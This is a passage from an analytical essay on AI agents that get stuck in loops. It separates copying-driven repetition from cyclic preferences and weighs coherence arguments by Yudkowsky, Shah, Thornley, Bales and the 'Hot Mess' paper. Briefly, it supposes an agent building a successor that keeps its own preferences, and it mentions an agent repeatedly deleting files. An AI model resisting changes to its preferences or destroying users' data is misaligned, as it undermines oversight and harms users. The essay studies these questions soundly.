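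Changing the figures also helps distinguish the two kinds of loop. The rule in the previous section picks the faster setting only if the times differ by more than five minutes. If C took 14 minutes instead of 18, an agent following this rule would stay at C, because A would be only four minutes faster. An agent that was merely repeating its earlier sequence of choices would still return to A.

A result from Abels and colleagues suggests some caution about using fresh contexts. Their models also answered questions about dividing money and supporting environmental causes, with a new conversation for each separate question or list of related questions. Without special instructions, all three models weighted their own payoff and the other person's about equally in these answers. In the games, they gave their partner's payoff almost no weight. Even in the final round, when there was nothing left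 to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers predicted.

This doesn't show that history was responsible, because the questions and the games differed in many other ways. But it means an agent's answers to isolated questions may not reflect the preferences it acts on. Finding no cycle in a fresh context is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. If a cycle appears there, the agent can't have copied it from the log.

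### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Even if a researcher ran all seven tests, more than one explanation would fit the results. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They studied machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

They describe an agent in two parts. A reward function R gives a number to every action in every state, and so represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every state. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An explanation of the agent's behaviour is a pair of p and R with

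p(R) = π

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So any behaviour is compatible with any wants, as long as the observer allows for suitable mistakes by the agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three odd explanations that work for every policy. Applied to the backup log, they look like this:

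| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, since every action has a reward of zero | It makes the moves A to B, B to C and C to A regardless of reward |
| To make exactly these moves | It always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these moves | It always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

In the second row, the agent goes in circles and gets exactly what it wants. The behavior in the first row resembles copying because the agent makes the moves without valuing their results.

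Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any valid pair of p and R determines the policy, because applying p to R produces it. A program that computes the policy needs only a few more instructions to construct any of the three odd explanations, so each of them is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

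Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back also takes very little code. Saying that an agent clumsily tries to save time and space is thus about as simple as saying that it clumsily tries to waste them. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify exactly where and how much the agent goes wrong. The part they prove assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

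Observing more of the agent's behavior doesn't solve the problem, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent will do in every state. A state can include the agent's whole history, so shortening or rewording that history only shows what the agent does in other states, which the theorem also covers.

The experiments are useful when combined with an assumption about what counts as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since observation alone can't supply them. The fresh-context test requires assuming that a preference between two settings doesn't depend on a record that contains no new information about either.

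This is plausible but disputable. Someone who eats at the same restaurant every Friday because it has become a tradition chooses based on history, and may value the tradition for its own sake. An agent like that would stop its lap in a fresh context, just as a copying agent would. The experiment would still show that the history caused the lap, which is all a developer needs to know to stop it.

### What evidence from inside the model adds

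Two agents can behave identically but compute their choices in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

Alice may have called because she wants to win money and her estimate from the cards was that she would win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and called because his confidence led her to expect that she would lose. She calls in both cases, but a program written for the first goal would use the cards and call when the probability of winning is above one half, while a program for the second would use Bob's behaviour and call when it is below one half.

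Reading Alice's program answers the question only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. A language model's internal variables have no labels, so researchers have to work out by experiment what each one represents.

A researcher could switch off a looping agent's induction heads, both in the middle of the log and in a fresh context. If the agent in the example above only copies, its chance of moving on should fall from 88 toward 50 per cent in the middle of the log and stay at 50 per cent in the fresh context. If it only follows cyclic preferences, both figures should stay near 88 per cent. If its choices change in the fresh context as well, the intervention has probably damaged something else, such as its ability to compare the options. This is a real risk, because switching off these heads also made a model much worse at classification tasks.

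## Why does the difference matter for arguments that capable agents will be coherent?

According to coherence arguments, agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they want, and capable agents avoid such losses, so capable agents should end up choosing consistently. Whether an AI agent that goes in circles is evidence against this depends on why it does so.

### The argument, premise by premise

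*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with a money pump that uses slices of pizza. Yudkowsky calls paying to trade slices in a circle a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have done strictly better. In this case, the better strategy is to keep the original slice.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

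1. The agent has preferences over its options and chooses by them.
2. If these preferences form a cycle, or are inconsistent in certain other ways, the agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy and lose something it wants.
3. Capable agents stop doing what costs them things they want.
4. So capable agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

To maximise expected utility is to give each outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and take the action a with the highest

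EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action.

Yudkowsky argues for the second premise at length and treats the third more cautiously. He claims that if people can't see a powerful agent harming itself in a particular respect, it will look coherent to them in a corresponding respect.

The argument also covers inconsistencies other than cycles. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky turns this into a loss with a switch that starts at "$1 million for certain". A coin toss will decide whether the person gets what the switch selects or gets nothing. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back,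 so they have spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started. Their preferences contain no cycle, so an agent without cyclic preferences can still fail to maximise expected utility.

### Where a repetition loop drops out

The model that wrote the ferry log in the first section never preferred a step of its loop to the alternative, so the first premise doesn't apply.

The loop wastes the developer's computing time and gives the user a useless page, but the second premise applies only if the model itself loses something it wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

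An agent that wants something can also fall into a repetition loop. Suppose the agent in the search log wants the budget file, but copying makes it keep typing the wrong name. It loses something it wants, even though its preferences may be consistent. The second premise is about losses that come from inconsistent preferences, so it doesn't cover this loss, which comes from copying.

A repetition loop reveals little about an agent's preferences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks that 1 in 20 agents has cyclic preferences, and that repetition loops occur in 30 per cent of runs whether or not the agent has such preferences. Seeing a loop leaves the observer's estimate at 1 in 20. Now suppose a log shows the agent going from option A to B to C and back to A. If this sequence occurs in 50 per cent of runs by agents with cyclic preferences and in 2 per cent of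 runs by other agents, which may be copying a pattern, then seeing it once multiplies the odds by 25. They rise from 1/19 to about 1.3, a probability of about 57 per cent.

The same goes for a loop that disappears. If a developer trains a model on less repetitive text or raises the temperature, repetition loops should become rarer whatever the agent's preferences. Even a decision-level cycle can end without the preferences changing. A program that blocks repeated tool calls would stop the backup agent from setting the compression to B a second time, but the agent would still prefer B to A.

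### Consistent preferences, inconsistent conduct

The argument's conclusion is about how an agent acts, and repetition loops are relevant to that. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his spending will look as though he had put a consistent price on a life, perhaps $500,000, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. The claim is that an observer can describe his choices this way whatever his reasoning, even if he has never thought of such a number.

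A model that repeats itself doesn't fit a description of this kind, at least not one in terms of its task. If the task is to describe a port and tokens cost money, stopping after the first copy of the ferry sentence would give the user the same information for less money. By the standards of the task, repeating the sentence is therefore dominated by stopping, even if the model has no preferences or only consistent ones.

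An agent can have consistent preferences without acting like an expected-utility maximiser. Qwen3-8B may be an example, since its portfolio choices are mostly transitive but it often gets stuck in action loops. How much this matters depends on the length of the task. Suppose an agent with perfectly consistent preferences has a 0.1 per cent chance at each step of entering a loop that it can't leave. It will get through 100 steps without a loop about 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time, and 10,000 steps almost never. Expected utility would therefore predict this agent's behaviour well on short tasks but poorly on long ones.

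Repetition loops in today's models don't refute Yudkowsky's conclusion, because it applies only to agents that people can't see running in circles. People can easily see when a model is stuck repeating a sentence, so models that do this don't yet meet his condition. He also allows that a powerful machine might go in circles because avoiding this is too hard to compute, but he expects that people wouldn't notice.

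### A utility function for every loop

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a well-known objection to drawing conclusions about behaviour from coherence. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system isn't goal-directed just because it maximises some utility function.

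We can verify the first step with the ferry log. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history of the world in which the model writes exactly those five sentences, and 0 to every other history, the model is a perfect utility maximiser. A utility function built the same way makes the backup agent a perfect maximiser too.

The distinction between kinds of loop supports Shah's objection. The ferry log is a real case where we can write down a utility function, but it corresponds to nothing that produced the text. But his objection also applies to decision-level cycles. If utility functions can range over whole histories, no loop of either kind is incoherent, so we can't use a coherence argument to predict whether agents will loop.

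One reply is to limit what counts as an outcome. Suppose the backup agent cares only about which setting is in force and how much working time it has left. A full lap then leaves it with the same setting and less time, and no utility function that values time can explain that. Yudkowsky's examples work this way. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, makes three trades at inconsistent rates and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. This is a loss only if she values apples.

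If the backup agent's preferences caused the cycle, limiting the outcomes makes the agent incoherent again. This doesn't make the ferry model incoherent, because listing the possible pages of text doesn't give the model a preference among them. Likewise, if Alice had merely repeated three trades from an example she had read, she would have ended with the same fruit, but nobody could infer her preferences from that.

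AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* offers a different reply. It grants that a coherent agent could do anything. For example, an agent that only twitches might value whole histories of twitching. But an agent whose preferences repeatedly lead to losses has a reason to revise them, which makes some kinds of behaviour less likely even if coherence arguments rule none out.

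The argument that capable agents will be coherent seems right for agents with conflicting preferences, but it relies on the agent's own losses to give it a reason to revise. The backup agent would have such a reason if it could see what it was losing. A model without relevant preferences has no such reason to stop repeating a sentence, so any pressure to stop has to come from outside the model.

### Preferences with gaps

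John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they meet four conditions, one of which is transitivity. Independence rules out the preferences in the switch example. Continuity requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome for the sake of a better one. Completeness requires the agent, for any two options, either to prefer one or to be indifferent between them.

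The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must meet all four conditions to avoid losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Yudkowsky names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument, but Thornley objects that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent between the two, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have what he calls a preferential gap.

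Gaps matter here because they can produce a loop that wastes time between just two options. Suppose a backup agent has a gap between setting A, which is fast, and setting B, which saves space, and losing ten minutes to change the setting doesn't make it prefer either one. The agent may move from A to B, back to A and on to B again, losing ten minutes each time. The accumulated loss never gives it a reason to stop, because the time already spent is the same whatever it does next. This can happen without any cycle in the agent's strict preferences or any change in them over time.

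Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent turned down earlier. The agent can leave A for B, but it can't then return to A with ten minutes less, because it could have kept A and the ten minutes. He argues that this policy protects against every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. It also never forces the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

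The policy requires a memory of past choices, which today's agents often lack. Agents in DeLoop repeated many more calls once a summary had replaced their earlier steps. An agent could lose the record of having turned down A in the same way, and then go back and forth even while trying to follow the policy. Separating the causes of loops helps Thornley here, because this loop depends on both a gap in the preferences and a gap in the record, so a better record would end it without making the preferences complete.

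Defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley reads the word "theorem" too strictly. Yudkowsky writes that nothing in his essay is a proof. He claims only that each way of visibly harming oneself corresponds to some kind of consistency that would prevent it. This reply is fair, but it leaves a weaker conclusion, since an agent could avoid those harms and still have gaps in its preferences. In practice the difference may shrink, because each option the agent turns down limits what it can choose later. After many choices, it could come to behave like an agent with complete preferences.

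### How strong is the pressure?

The third premise is that capable agents get rid of whatever makes them lose things they want. The argument for it is that developers work hard to make systems competent, keep the best ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If open exploitation interferes with competence, these efforts should eliminate it.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales disputes the premise. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle even if each member's ranking is transitive. Boards keep voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or voting has other advantages.

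Bales also thinks that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. A money pump is only dangerous if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. Such a person could usually exploit a perfectly consistent agent too, for example by feeding it false information. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation, which could instead be used to make the agent better at something else.

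Repetition loops differ from cyclic preferences on nearly all of these points:

| | Repetition loop | Decision-level cycle from cyclic preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who loses | The user and the developer | The agent as well, by its own preferences |
| When it does harm | On ordinary requests, without an exploiter | When the right options come up in the right order |
| How easy it is to see | Exact copies stand out | Each step can have a sensible reason |
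| What can remove it | Different training text, decoding rules or penalties | Changed preferences, or enough foresight to avoid the cycle |
| What its removal costs the agent | No preference | At least one preference it now has |

The last row is perhaps the most important. Bales points out that an agent with cyclic preferences may not want a successor without them. Suppose the backup agent, which prefers A to C, builds a successor that ranks C above B above A. The successor would spend ten minutes of work moving from A to C, which the present agent considers worse. Every other way of breaking the cycle has a similar drawback, because it also gives up a preference. An agent that wanted its successor to finish tasks would have no such reason to preserve repetition loops.

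Repetition loops should therefore disappear sooner than cyclic preferences. Bales ends with a weaker version of the third premise, on which AI systems face pressure to avoid exploitation mainly in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Loops on ordinary requests are common and expensive enough to attract that kind of pressure, even without an exploiter. Developers' efforts would make loops rarer from one generation of models to the next anyway, so a decline isn't a sign that the models' preferences are becoming more consistent.

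But training can also encourage loops. Training for likelihood teaches models to copy, and loops returned when developers began to train models to reason at length. Pressure to loop less can make an agent stop sooner without making it much more successful, as happened with the smallest model in DeLoop.

The distinction doesn't affect one of Bales's criticisms, which is that nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however tiny. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss and involves no loop.

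### "Whatever it reliably does is what it prefers"

Economists often infer preferences from choices. Someone could go further and argue that a model that reliably repeats the ferry sentence prefers to repeat it, and that there is no other fact about its preferences. On this view, a repetition loop is no different from any other cycle of choices.

Using the word "preference" this way is possible but self-defeating. By the same reasoning as in Shah's objection, the ferry model has a perfectly consistent preference for the text it produces, and so does any system with stable behaviour. The objection removes the difference between the two kinds of loop, but it also means that neither could be incoherent.

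The usage also leads to poor predictions about new situations. Someone who wanted a page full of ferry sentences would use a tool that pastes the sentence a hundred times if they had one, and would choose the repetitive page over a normal one. A model that is only copying should do neither. None of the studies discussed here ran this test, but it would be simple to run and would distinguish wanting a result from only producing it.

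Reliable behaviour can matter more than its cause. If an agent repeatedly deletes someone's files, the owner won't much care whether it prefers to. But the cause matters when someone wants to stop the agent or predict what it will do elsewhere. The distinction between a repetition loop and a cycle of preferences also rests on an assumption about what counts as a preference, since behaviour alone can't settle what an agent prefers.

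### "There are only token probabilities"

One could object from the other side that a language model has no preferences because it only has token probabilities. When the backup agent switches to B, the model gives a high probability to the token "B" in a tool call. When the ferry model repeats itself, it gives a high probability to "The" and then to "ferry". There seems to be no level at which one of them decides and the other doesn't.

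Repetition loops and cycles among preferred options both arise from token probabilities, but those probabilities can depend on different things. One agent's probability of changing the setting may depend on the backup times and file sizes, and another's on the pattern in its history. The tests in the previous section are meant to detect this difference. Similarly, a chess program that picks a strong move and one that repeats a move because of a fault both run on electric currents, but we can still say that only the first is evaluating positions.

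The objection does count against a clean division. The options and the history can both influence the same probability, so a single step may be partly a choice and partly a copy. A model might also respond to its options in a questionnaire but not in a task. Zhou and Ackerman found something like this, since the models they tested wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. If a model has no stable preferences at all, the first premise of the coherence argument fails for everything the model does, which is a bigger problem for that argument than for the distinction.

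### Incoherence as variation between runs

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of incoherence. They describe language models as dynamical systems that need training before they act like optimisers, so they ask whether a model that fails makes the same mistake every time, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or makes different mistakes.

To measure this, they run one fixed model on the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

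error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

On coding tasks, the researchers compare the set of tests the model's code passes with the full set. The table applies this measure to one test and three invented agents that pass it unless they get stuck in a loop.

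| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enters the same loop in every run | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops in half of its runs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Loops in one run out of ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

With a single test and a pass rate of p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. The most reliable agent therefore has the highest error-incoherence. An agent that always loops counts as perfectly coherent in its errors, so its failure is classed with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

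The same cyclic preferences can also produce low or high error-incoherence. Suppose the user wants the compression to stay at A, and the backup agent goes around its cycle until it reaches a limit on the number of changes. If the limit is always 100, the agent ends at B every time, and its error-incoherence is 0. If the limit depends on how busy the computer is, the agent might end at each setting a third of the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.5 when measured with squared errors.

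The measure therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of loop, and a low value isn't a sign of consistent preferences. For example, in one of the paper's experiments, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser as it moved step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The smaller models eventually lost the path and got stuck, which reduced their variance and made them look more coherent.

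In existing models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions explain only part of this, because longer runs on the same question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones at similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy.

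Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, objects that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", while the paper measures something else. By the paper's measure, a broken model that always gives the same output would count as extremely coherent. The critique also rejects the paper's argument from the fact that optimisers are vanishingly rare among all possible dynamical systems, because systems that write grammatical English are vanishingly rare too, and training still produces them.

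In replies to the critique, members of the research team agreed about the broken model. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and added that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript resemble one another. A repetition loop is an extreme case of that resemblance. If a model gets stuck on a different sentence each time, it can be as consistent as possible within each run and still vary a great deal between runs.

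The findings count against the idea that capable agents will act like expected-utility maximisers on long tasks, at least for models from 2025. They are much weaker evidence about preferences, because an agent with consistent preferences and unreliable execution would also vary from run to run. Loops may account for some of the variation, because longer runs offer more chances to enter one, and a run that ends in a loop will usually have a different result from one that doesn't. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate what causes the variation, so how much of it comes from loops is unknown.
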